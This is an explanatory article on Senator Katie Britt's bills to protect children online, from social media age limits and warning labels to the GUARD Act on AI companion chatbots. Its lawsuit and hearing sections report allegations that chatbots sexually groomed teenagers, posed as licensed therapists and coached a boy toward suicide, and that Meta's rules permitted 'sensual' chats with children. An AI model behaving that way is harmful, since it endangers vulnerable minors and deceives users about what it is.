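# Senator Katie Britt on AI companion chatbots and protecting minors

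## Britt's career and her bills on children and social media

Katie Britt is a Republican US senator from Alabama and a lead sponsor of the GUARD Act, an October 2025 bill that would bar people under 18 from AI companions. An AI chatbot is software that responds to open-ended input with replies its developer did not write in advance. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional connection or therapy. A teenager might tell one about a bad day at school and get a reply that reads like a message from a friend. Britt sits on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handled the bill. She voted there in April 2026 to send it to the full Senate, according to her office's press release, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). She had already worked out her views about technology companies in three bills on social media before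 she turned to chatbots.

Britt was born in Enterprise, Alabama, in 1982. She joined Senator Richard Shelby's staff in 2004 and became his press secretary. She earned a law degree from the University of Alabama in 2013 and practised in Birmingham, where she started the government-affairs branch of the firm Butler Snow. She returned to work on Shelby's 2016 reelection campaign and stayed as his chief of staff until 2018. From 2019 to 2021 she ran the Business Council of Alabama, one of the state's most powerful lobbying groups. She won Shelby's seat in 2022 and became the first woman elected to the Senate from Alabama.

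Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy ranked Britt the least bipartisan senator of 2023, but she has a Democratic partner on every one of her technology bills.

After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that covers its subject. If the committee's chair takes it up, members hold a markup, a meeting where they amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. A bill the committee approves goes on the Senate's calendar, but the majority leader doesn't have to call a floor vote. The Senate and House must both pass the same text before the president can sign it. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027.

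### From age checks to an age limit

In April 2023, less than four months after taking office, Britt joined Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas in introducing her first bill on the subject, the *Protecting Kids on Social Media Act* (2023). It was the strictest of her social-media bills. Platforms would have had to verify the age of every account holder, including adults, by a stronger method than asking for a birth date. Children under 13 could have viewed posts without logging in but could not have held accounts. Teenagers from 13 to 17 would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account, and a parent who later withdrew consent could have had the account shut down. The bill would also have barred platforms from using a person's data in a recommendation algorithm unless they reasonably believed that person was an adult.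 They could still have suggested more football videos to a teenager who was watching one, because that suggestion depends on the video and not on the viewer's history.

Checking everyone's age creates a privacy problem, so the bill included protections. Platforms could not have used the age data for anything else, and they would not have had to demand government identification. The Commerce Department would have run a voluntary pilot program that checked a person's documents or official records once and issued a free digital credential. Users would have chosen what information the program passed to a platform, and the program would have kept no record of which platforms they joined.

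Children's advocates came out against the bill the same day. Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy all expressed concern in Common Sense Media's *Statement from Children's Advocacy Groups on New Social Media Bill* (2023). Common Dreams reported that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, wanted Congress to put the burden on companies and keep the government out of "the middle of the parent-child relationship". Josh Golin of Fairplay thanked Britt and her colleagues by name but said their bill would not bring a safer internet any closer.

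The Kids Off Social Media Act replaced the 2023 bill in May 2024. Senator Katie Britt's office announced it in *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Ted Cruz, Chris Murphy Introduce Legislation* (2024) as an updated version of the earlier bill, which understates the change.

| | Protecting Kids on Social Media Act (2023) | Kids Off Social Media Act (reintroduced 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for an account | 13 | 13 |
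| Age verification | Platforms must verify every user | No requirement |
| Parental consent | Ages 13 to 17 need it | No requirement |
| Recommendations based on personal data | Off limits under 18 | Off limits under 17 |
| Digital identity credential | Voluntary federal pilot | No provision |
| Schools | No provision | Must filter social media on federally funded networks |

On the page *America's kids are in crisis*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, the sponsors explain how a platform would find children under 13 without checking anyone's age. Companies already hold birth dates, photographs and lists of the channels people follow, and would have to use that information. A company without actual knowledge of a user's age would have no obligations toward that user.

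This fits poorly with Britt's own argument for the bill. In a February 2025 floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Kids Off Social Media Act* (2025), she attacked the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which limits the data that websites may collect on children under 13. The law applies only where a site knows the child's age, and she argued that companies therefore "simply choose not to verify". She cited a 2021 survey by Thorn, an organization that fights child sexual abuse, in which 49 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had used Instagram and 69 percent had used TikTok. She seems right that the law gives companies a reason not to verify ages, but the bill also depends on what the company knows, so it leaves much of that incentive in place, even if the duty to use existing data weakens it. The GUARD Act goes back to age verification.

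ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, objected in *The Kids Off Social Media Act Misses the Mark* (2025) that the bill makes compliance harder for platforms that already exclude children under 13, and that it limits users' ability to customize what they see. The second objection has some merit for a 16-year-old, who could still search for and follow accounts but would get a chronological feed.

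The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on February 5, 2025, eight days after its reintroduction. It reached the Senate calendar on June 30, 2025, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Kids Off Social Media Act* (2025). A House version, the *Kids Off Social Media Act* (2026), followed in February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by May, Cruz wanted to move the Senate bill together with other child-safety measures, but the House preferred its own package.

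None of this would have applied to companion chatbots, at least not the simplest kind. The 2023 bill defined a social media platform as a service whose users publish or distribute content to the public or to one another, and it exempted services that provide content without letting users spread their own. On a plain reading, the bill would not cover an app in which a teenager talks only to a chatbot.

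### The warning label

The Stop the Scroll Act would require much less of platforms. Britt and John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat who has spoken openly about his own depression, introduced it in September 2024, after Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for a warning label on social media. In a Senate speech, Britt said the bill "isn't a cure" and compared the label to a doctor's advice to eat less sugar, which the patient is free to ignore (Congressional Record, 2024).

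The *Stop the Scroll Act* (2025), the version they filed in May 2025, would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, 180 days from enactment to write rules for the label, with the Surgeon General's agreement. Starting one year after enactment, every user in the United States would see the label each time they opened a platform. It would warn them of possible harm to mental health and direct them to help, including the 988 suicide and crisis line. Users would have to either leave or acknowledge the risk to continue, and the label would reappear after each hour of continuous use. Platforms could not hide it in the terms of service or let users turn it off.

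The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules. If a company knowingly or repeatedly broke the law, a state could multiply a maximum civil fine by the number of days of violation or the number of users who never saw the label, whichever is greater. A platform with tens of millions of American users could therefore face very large fines.

The first version, which Bill Sponsor reproduces as the *Stop the Scroll Act* (2024), did not require the label to reappear every hour. It also tied the label to access from a server in the United States, whereas the later text refers to the user's physical location. The findings, in which Congress gives its reasons for the bill, changed too. In 2024 they referred to health impacts "caused by" social media platforms. In 2025 the drafters changed this to "associated with" and added a line about "clear, factual risk disclosures", probably with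 court challenges in mind.

The version that the Senate Commerce Committee passed on April 14, 2026 is narrower again. It covers only users under 18, who would see a pop-up when they open the app, according to Senator Katie Britt's office in *U.S. Senator Katie Britt, John Fetterman's Bill to Create Warning Label Requirement* (2026). The committee adopted a substitute text from Fetterman and approved the bill by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Nine Bipartisan Bills*. A voice vote leaves no record of who supported the bill, and Britt did not vote because she is not on the committee. Limiting the label to minors answers the complaint that adults don't need a federal pop-up every time they check their messages. But platforms would have to work out which users are minors before showing the label, a problem the earlier versions had avoided.

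States have passed their own warning-label laws for social media. New York enacted one in December 2025, and Minnesota's was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, Techlicious reported in *Social Media Apps May Soon Carry Cigarette Style Warning Labels*. These laws raise a legal difficulty because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, governments have had fairly wide room to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Requirements to make other kinds of statements usually face a much harder legal test.

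The early rulings are not encouraging for Britt. In November 2025 a federal district judge blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to show minors notices about social media's effects on health, finding that it probably compelled speech unconstitutionally. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had brought the case. In March 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit refused to let Texas require health warnings on pornography sites, but upheld the state's age checks for them. The same court upheld graphic warnings on cigarette packets that month, so courts may allow a frightening label if the science behind it is settled enough. The strength of the evidence on social media therefore matters in court as well as in politics.

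### Does social media cause the crisis?

Britt's public position is that social media is causing children's suffering, at least in large part. In a 2024 speech she cautioned against "blaming just one culprit", but a few minutes later she called the addictive quality of social media the root cause. By February 2025 she was describing the crisis as "clearly and undeniably linked" to social media.

Britt cites alarming figures on the crisis. One in five Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2021, and among girls the share was 29 percent. By her account, teenage depression more than doubled between 2011 and 2019, and suicide rates among people aged 10 to 24 rose by almost 60 percent after a stable decade. A third of high-school girls had seriously considered suicide, and 9 percent of all high-school students had attempted it. These figures show that something went badly wrong,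 but they don't show the cause. Much else changed in the same years, and two trends rising together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Britt sometimes overstates the evidence. She told the Senate in 2025 that, in Meta's internal research, a third of the teenage girls on Instagram reported that it made them feel worse and that they could not stop. The finding that Schatz's office quotes is more limited: 32 percent of girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse *when they already felt bad about their bodies*. It is still damning that Meta knew this, but the finding describes girls at a vulnerable moment. Britt's press releases also cite eight hours and 39 minutes of daily screen use among teenagers, a figure that covers screens of every kind.

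Her best statistic, which comes from Murthy, is that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media have double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. The figure is based on a 2019 study in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Kira Riehm and colleagues, who tracked 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. They recorded social media use in one year and symptoms in the next, and adjusted for earlier mental health. That is much better than measuring both at the same time, but it can't rule out that something else, such as trouble at home, causes both heavy social media use and depression.

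In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), Jason Nagata and colleagues followed 11,876 children from about age 10 and compared each child with that child's own average, which removes stable differences between families. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use afterwards. The standardized effects were small, 0.07 and 0.09, and other changes during the year could still explain some of them.

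To test whether social media affects mental health, researchers need access to it to vary for reasons unrelated to mood. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the fact that Facebook opened at 775 American colleges at different times. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, they estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment, paying about 35,000 adult users of Facebook or Instagram to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 election. Deactivating for six weeks rather than one improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The Instagram effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25, which fits Britt's worry about girls.

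Sceptics also have respectable evidence. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* Britt quoted on the Senate floor, and his collaborator Zach Rausch have objected that Ferguson mixed experiments with long breaks from social media and ones with breaks of only a few days, when withdrawal may hide any benefit. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population.

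These estimates are strikingly close. The two camps mostly disagree about whether an effect somewhat under a tenth of a standard deviation is real and whether it matters. If one teenager in ten is above the threshold for depression and symptoms follow a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.085 standard deviations raises that share to roughly 11.6 percent. Across a country, that is a very large number of children and probably enough to justify modest precautions, though it is far from a doubling. The true effect on young teenagers could be larger, since the best experiments used adults and one person taking a break from social media leaves their friends online. But "contributes to" is about as far as the evidence goes at present, and the 2025 bill's "associated with" is easier to defend than Britt's "undeniably".

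Juries have been more willing to find that social media causes harm. According to Britt's office, a New Mexico jury reached a $375 million verdict against Meta in March 2026 for failing to warn users and to protect children from predators, and a day later a California jury found Meta and Google liable for causing depression and anxiety. In a case like the California one, the jury decides whether a product harmed a particular plaintiff, which is a different question from the one the studies examine. A product can seriously harm some children while barely changing a national average.

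Britt discussed the verdicts at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2026. According to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Continues Calls for Federal Action to Protect Children* (2026), she questioned Rachel Lanier, a lawyer whom she praised for getting "real results", and told her that every parent should know the platforms "are actually designed to addict our children". She added that a younger child is more likely to become a lifetime user and make the company more money. Her argument is about design and motive, so it doesn't depend on the population statistics being dramatic.

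Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued to Britt that legislation was needed. She said plaintiffs had spent decades trying to get past Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, and that a $300 million loss means little to a company worth $400 billion. Leary wanted new statutes alongside private lawsuits. "The time to act is now," Britt answered. A month earlier, when the label bill cleared committee, Alabama Daily News had quoted Britt in *Senate panel advances Britt's bill protecting kids online* on why parents were losing patience. She listed "AI chatbots and our young people" first.

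## The GUARD Act of October 2025 and Britt's case for it

Britt began working on chatbots in August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesperson told AFP, in *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025), that company policy prohibited content that sexualizes children. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, opened an investigation. He wrote in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that Meta had confirmed the reports and retracted the rules only after they came to light.

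Senator Brian Schatz's office (2025) published a second letter, dated August 19, with Britt and Schatz as its first two signers. Hawley also signed, as did seven more Democrats. The senators asked Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children. They also asked how long Meta thought a minor should spend with a chatbot, and what its chatbots did when a child seemed at risk of self-harm. The senators knew that Meta had reportedly withdrawn some of the rules, but they couldn't tell what had replaced them.

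The letter was about what Meta's rules allowed. Britt went further on CNN in December and described children as young as nine having "sensual relationships" with Meta's chatbots, though the letter cites no such cases.

On September 16, Hawley's subcommittee, which includes Britt, heard from three parents, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had opposed Britt's first social-media bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) is the official record. Britt asked Prinstein what happens when teenagers replace friends with chatbots. He answered that the quality of teenage friendships is among the best predictors of health and income decades later, and that time with a chatbot takes time away from those friendships. When she asked about long-term effects, he said researchers desperately needed more evidence because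 the technology was so new. His warning about a generation growing up without close friends is therefore a prediction, though it rests on solid research about friendship.

Britt then asked each witness to name one thing that companies or Congress should do. Much of the GUARD Act is in their answers.

| Witness | Request | Introduced GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Jane Doe", a mother from Texas | Safety checks before release | No |
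| Megan Garcia, a mother from Florida | Testing before release, publication of company research, and age verification to keep minors off chatbots | Age verification, but a ban only on companions |
| Matthew Raine, a father from California | Chatbots that refuse to go along with self-harm, whatever the user's age | Partly, through a new crime that covers adults too |
| Robbie Torney | Strong age checks and no AI companions for minors | Yes |
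| Mitch Prinstein | Reminders that a chatbot isn't human, no posing as a therapist, no sale of children's data, and clear liability | The first two, with data limits only for age checks and no new right for families to sue |

Hawley has said that the bill "in many ways" started with a conversation after a hearing, when Britt asked him why Congress could never do anything to protect children. He didn't name the hearing, but it was most likely the September one, because he introduced the bill six weeks later. He told the story while thanking Britt at the April 2026 markup, and her office published it, so it may overstate her role. It is evidence that she pushed for a bill, but not that she drafted it. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had also argued at the September hearing that chatbots needed separate action.

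### The families' lawsuits

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. Character.AI is an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia told the subcommittee that the app's chatbots had sexually groomed her son and claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him to get help from a person.

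The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The defendants also settled four other cases, Clare Duffy of CNN reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because Garcia's case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

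Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He first used ChatGPT for homework, and his parents allege that it became his confidant and then coached him towards suicide. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

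The Raines' case is still open. They opposed joining it to other suits against OpenAI, but the Superior Court of California combined them in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families would lose their strict product liability claims, which don't require proof that the company was careless, but keep their negligence claims.

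State governments have started suing too. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tim Bernard and Justin Hendrix, 2026).

Hawley's office announced the GUARD Act by describing children who had killed or hurt themselves "at the direct prompting of AI chatbots", which presents the families' central allegation as fact. The conversations the parents describe are appalling, and a company should have to answer for them. But suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court has yet decided how much these chatbots contributed.

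### What the introduced text would require

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill on October 28, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), the official print, lists five other original sponsors: Blumenthal, Britt, Murphy, Mark Warner of Virginia and Mark Kelly of Arizona. The sponsors' press releases left Kelly out. By December 10, when Hawley's office published *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), six more senators had joined, for a total of five Republicans and seven Democrats.

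The bill as introduced defines a chatbot broadly, excluding only services that give limited replies and can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose, such as an airline's refund assistant. It would apply to anyone who offers a chatbot to people in the United States, including small developers.

A humanlike chatbot counts as an AI companion if its design encourages, or merely facilitates, simulated emotional interaction or therapy. Character.AI clearly fits. ChatGPT is harder to classify, because OpenAI sells it as a general assistant but many people confide in it. If a court read "facilitate" narrowly, the ban on companions might not cover ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

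The GUARD Act would require chatbot users to have accounts. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing account until its owner proved their age. They would also have to verify every new user's age and recheck accounts periodically. Companies could accept government identification or another commercially reasonable method that reliably separates adults from minors. They could not simply ask for a birth date, or treat someone as an adult for sharing a device or internet address with a verified adult.

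This covers many more people than the ban on companions requires. Even a 50-year-old who uses a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets would have to prove their age.

Companies could collect only the data they needed for the age check, would have to encrypt it when sending it, and could keep it no longer than necessary. They could hire an outside firm to do the checking but could not share age data with "any other entity". Those two rules are consistent only if the outside firm collects the data itself, which the text does not state explicitly.

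If an age check identified a user as a minor, the bill would require the company to block that user from its AI companions. Parents could not consent to an exception, even for a 17-year-old. Minors could still use chatbots that didn't count as companions, for example to get help with algebra. Garcia had asked for a broader ban at the hearing, saying that no one under 18 should have access to chatbots.

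The GUARD Act would require every chatbot to tell users at the start of each conversation, and again every 30 minutes, that it is not human. A chatbot could not claim to be a person or a licensed professional, and it would have to remind users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. These rules would apply to adults as well as minors.

The GUARD Act would create two criminal offences. The first covers anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. That includes getting them to describe or simulate such conduct, or to create images of it. The second covers chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce suicide, self-injury, or imminent physical or sexual violence. It is not limited to minors, so it partly meets Raine's request.

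Reckless disregard means going ahead despite awareness of a serious risk, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. If a company's testers found that its chatbot steered 13-year-olds into sexual role play and the company released it anyway, a prosecutor would have a case without showing that the company knew about any particular child. The bill's launch announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), refers only to companies that act "knowingly", so it understates the bill's reach.

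Under the GUARD Act, each criminal offence would carry a fine of up to $100,000 and no prison term. Breaking the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosure or companions could bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. A single fine of that size would be small for OpenAI or Meta, but if a court treated every unchecked account as a violation, 10,000 accounts could cost up to $1 billion. The bill's text leaves unclear how violations would be counted.

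The US attorney general could seek these civil penalties, while state attorneys general could ask only for court orders to stop violations. Families would get no new right to sue. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, leaving companies little time to build an age check for every chatbot user in the country. The Judiciary Committee changed several of these provisions in 2026.

### Could the companies have done this already?

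Britt made her case at a press conference on the day the bill was introduced. *Sen. Britt joins Senate colleagues on bill to protect minors* (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025) has the fullest account of her remarks. She argued that if AI was so brilliant, its makers could surely stop it from talking to children about sex, drugs and self-harm. "This is not hard," she said. She challenged the companies to adopt everything in the bill that day and guessed that they would refuse because of their "bottom line".

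The next day, October 29, Character.AI announced that it would do part of what the bill would require. It would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, although they could still use other features, such as making videos. Its decision, which took less than a month to carry out, is good evidence for Britt's view that a company can keep minors away from companions if it wants to.

Making a chatbot safe for the teenagers who do use it is harder. At the September hearing, Raine pointed out that ChatGPT would shut down some politically sensitive conversations, and said he could not believe OpenAI was unable to do the same for suicide. Companies can block topics, but a teenager in trouble may never use an obvious word, or may say the question is for a short story. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable during long conversations, the kind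 a lonely teenager is likely to have. Britt's claim that the task is "not hard" is about right for restricting access, provided the company knows the user's age, but it is too confident about everything else.

### Profits over people

The timing of the companies' changes gives some support to Britt's charge that they put profit first. Character.AI closed its chats to minors about a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the day the Raines sued and launched parental controls a month later. Meta withdrew its rules on romantic chats after reporters asked about them. By the day after the September hearing, all three companies were promising safer designs, according to NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025). Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October, before the bill, and paused teenagers' access to those characters in January 2026.

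Companies can also be slow because they don't understand a new product's dangers, so timing alone doesn't prove a motive. The August letter offers some more direct evidence about Meta. It cites reports that the company's leaders had grown impatient with managers for "moving too cautiously" on chatbots, and that safety measures had made the chatbots "boring". Britt and Schatz followed up in February 2026, asking why Meta had delayed making young users' accounts private by default. According to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta* (2026), from Britt's office, the question came from a newly unsealed court filing. That dispute is about social media, but it concerns the same company and a similar choice.

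Jane Doe's testimony also suggests that Character.AI does not put children first. She said the company had forced her family's case into arbitration by relying on a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

Character.AI gave up users when it decided to turn minors away, which complicates Britt's charge. The simplest explanation is that lawsuits and bad publicity had made those users expensive to keep. If so, companies do respond when harm costs them money, which is a good argument for legal penalties. Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, made much the same point at the hearing.

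Voluntary changes also have a weakness, since a company can reverse them and its competitors can ignore them. On CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) on December 28, Jake Tapper asked Britt about the changes at OpenAI and Character.AI. She called them "steps in the right direction" but said companies had put profits over people "time and time again".

### The shop on Main Street

Britt told Tapper that if "these things" were happening in a shop on an Alabama main street, "we would shut that store down". She had just mentioned sextortion and online bullying, and she then talked about children buying fentanyl-laced pills through Snapchat. Her main target was Section 230, the liability shield for online services, which she said protected AI companies only "to an extent". *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Joins CNN's State of the Union* (2025), her office's edited version of the interview, omits the words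 about sextortion and bullying, so a reader could easily think she was talking about chatbots.

The comparison is still somewhat persuasive for chatbots. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own software, not from other users, so the case for shielding the company from liability is weaker than it is for Snapchat. The GUARD Act does not amend Section 230, and its new crimes don't require it to, because Section 230 has never protected companies from federal criminal law. But Britt also told Tapper that companies should be "held liable" for pushing children towards suicide, and the bill would not help a family sue.

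The GUARD Act, as introduced, is probably more like an age limit at a bar than an order to close the business. Companies could still offer AI companions to adults, but they would have to verify ages and keep minors out. The bill would go further than the rules for bars by requiring age checks for every chatbot user, including people who don't use companions.

### Congress's delay

Britt criticized Congress as harshly as she did the companies. She asked Tapper how many more parents would have to tell devastating stories before Congress passed a law, and she agreed with him that the industry's money was influencing legislators. The Senate had passed another child-safety measure, the Kids Online Safety Act, 91 to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House.

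Delay is a reason to act, but it doesn't show that this bill is the right one. The figures Britt gave Tapper don't show that either. They were much the same statistics on teenage depression and suicide that she had used against social media. None was later than 2021, and Character.AI and ChatGPT both opened to the public in late 2022, so neither can explain those numbers. Her case for regulating chatbots depends mostly on the families' stories and on what the companies knew. The Judiciary Committee took another four months to vote on the bill.

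## The 2026 committee rewrite and the dispute over the ban

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, after adopting Hawley's complete rewrite by unanimous consent, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026). All 12 Republicans, including Britt, and all 10 Democrats voted for it. Some members had reservations despite the unanimous vote. Ted Cruz said the bill "still needs some revisions", and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, had concerns about the privacy of age checks, according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026).

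Before the vote, Britt repeated her October argument that companies able to build such powerful machines could also make them safe for children. "It is sick that we're having to sit here to make them do that," she said. She thanked the parents in the room and urged the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the Senate floor quickly. She didn't mention the rewrite in the remarks her office published.

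Hawley called the bill "very modest" and said that he and his cosponsors "could've gone a lot broader", Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. That description is fair for the rewrite's changes to the age checks, but less so for the ban on companions, which still has no exceptions.

The committee released the new text only after the meeting, according to Roll Call, which may be why some reporters described the old version. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* gave the maximum penalty as $100,000, and The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reported that every chatbot would have to verify ages, but the new text had changed both provisions.

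### What the committee changed

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), the official print from May 11, shows the introduced text struck through, followed by the reported text.

| | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Every chatbot user | Users of AI companions |
| What counts as a companion | A humanlike chatbot whose design encourages or facilitates emotional interaction | A chatbot that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further tests |
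| Accepted proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also bank, device or app-store records based on verified ID |
| Sexual-content offence | The chatbot poses a risk of drawing minors into explicit conduct | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct or presents it to them erotically |
| Suicide and violence offence | Protects users of any age | Protects minors only |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
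| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under the new definition, a companion must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must also either respond with persistent affection or engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". Alternatively, it can qualify by keeping up a character and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Character.AI's chatbots easily meet this definition.

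In one respect, ChatGPT may fit the reported text's definition of a companion better than it fit the introduced one. The introduced text focused on a chatbot's design, and OpenAI could argue that it designed a general assistant. The reported text focuses on how the chatbot behaves, and a teenager who tells ChatGPT about a breakup has made an emotional disclosure. A court would then have to decide whether a sympathetic reply simulates emotional interaction. The Fulcrum reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but the text has no exemption for general assistants. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a companion, OpenAI would have to check every user's age and shut out minors, restoring much of the breadth the committee meant to remove.

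The committee gave companies more ways to check ages. They could rely on information that a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system already holds, provided it came from verified identification. They could also use "any other commercially reasonable method", which probably includes software that estimates age from a selfie. Companies could not hire an age-checking firm based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The reported text applies the data-security rules to the checking firms too, but it keeps the ban on sharing age data with "any other entity". Read literally, that ban might stop a checking firm from telling a chatbot company which users had passed.

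The criminal offences are narrower. Companies would no longer commit a crime by designing or developing a dangerous chatbot, only by making it publicly available. The sexual-content offence now requires the chatbot to actually engage minors in explicit conduct or present it to them erotically, not just pose a risk to them. Reckless disregard still suffices, but a warning from the company's own testers would probably not be enough, because prosecutors would also need evidence about real minors.

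The suicide offence now covers only chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors. A company whose chatbot urged a 19-year-old to commit suicide would not break this law, although Matthew Raine had asked for protection at any age.

The higher penalties may also be harder to impose. The committee removed the US attorney general's power to issue subpoenas under the Act and barred the attorney general from writing rules that go beyond its text. As before, state attorneys general could seek only court orders.

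Every chatbot would still have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it isn't human. Britt's office understated this requirement by describing it as applying only to companion chatbots. Chatbots would also have to repeat at regular intervals that they don't provide medical or psychological services. They wouldn't have to repeat that they aren't human, which is odd because Mitch Prinstein had asked for that reminder.

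### One teenager, three chatbots

Suppose a 16-year-old uses one chatbot for algebra, another to return a pair of shoes, and a companion app in the evenings.

| Use | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Homework chatbot | Age check; allowed unless it counts as a companion | No age check; allowed unless it counts as a companion |
| Customer-service bot | No age check if it can discuss only the shop's business; otherwise age check, then allowed | No age check; allowed |
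| Companion app | Age check; barred | Age check; barred |

The homework chatbot is the hardest to classify. If it appears as a cartoon owl that remembers the student and asks about her week, it has a persistent character and arguably simulates a relationship, so she would lose access to it. Hawley told the committee that the bill would not affect schools' use of educational chatbots, according to the education news site K-12 Dive, but the text contains no such exemption. The bill covers only chatbots that a company makes "publicly available to end consumers", which may exclude a tutor that a school buys for its pupils, but not the same tutor downloaded by a student at home. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that tutors with a persona are a "gray area".

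The ban is less likely to affect the shoe shop's bot. Apologizing for a late parcel is very different from simulating a relationship, though critics point out that such bots often express sympathy with frustrated customers. Cruz's rival bill exempts customer service and education, and the GUARD Act could do the same.

Some companies might check ages even where the bill doesn't require it, because the criminal offences cover every chatbot. A company that knew it had many teenage users but did nothing to keep sexual content from them could be acting recklessly.

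### Identity checks for adults

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, campaigned against the bill as introduced. It credits the committee with fixing some of the broadest problems but still opposes the bill, mainly because adults would have to prove who they are before talking to a companion chatbot. Millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank, and others would stay away to protect their privacy.

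Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Fulcrum that age verification becomes "a form of identity verification", which could deter someone with a sensitive medical question. She was describing an age check on all chatbot users, which the committee had just removed. Her objection now applies to fewer people, but it may matter more to each of them, because people tell companion chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else.

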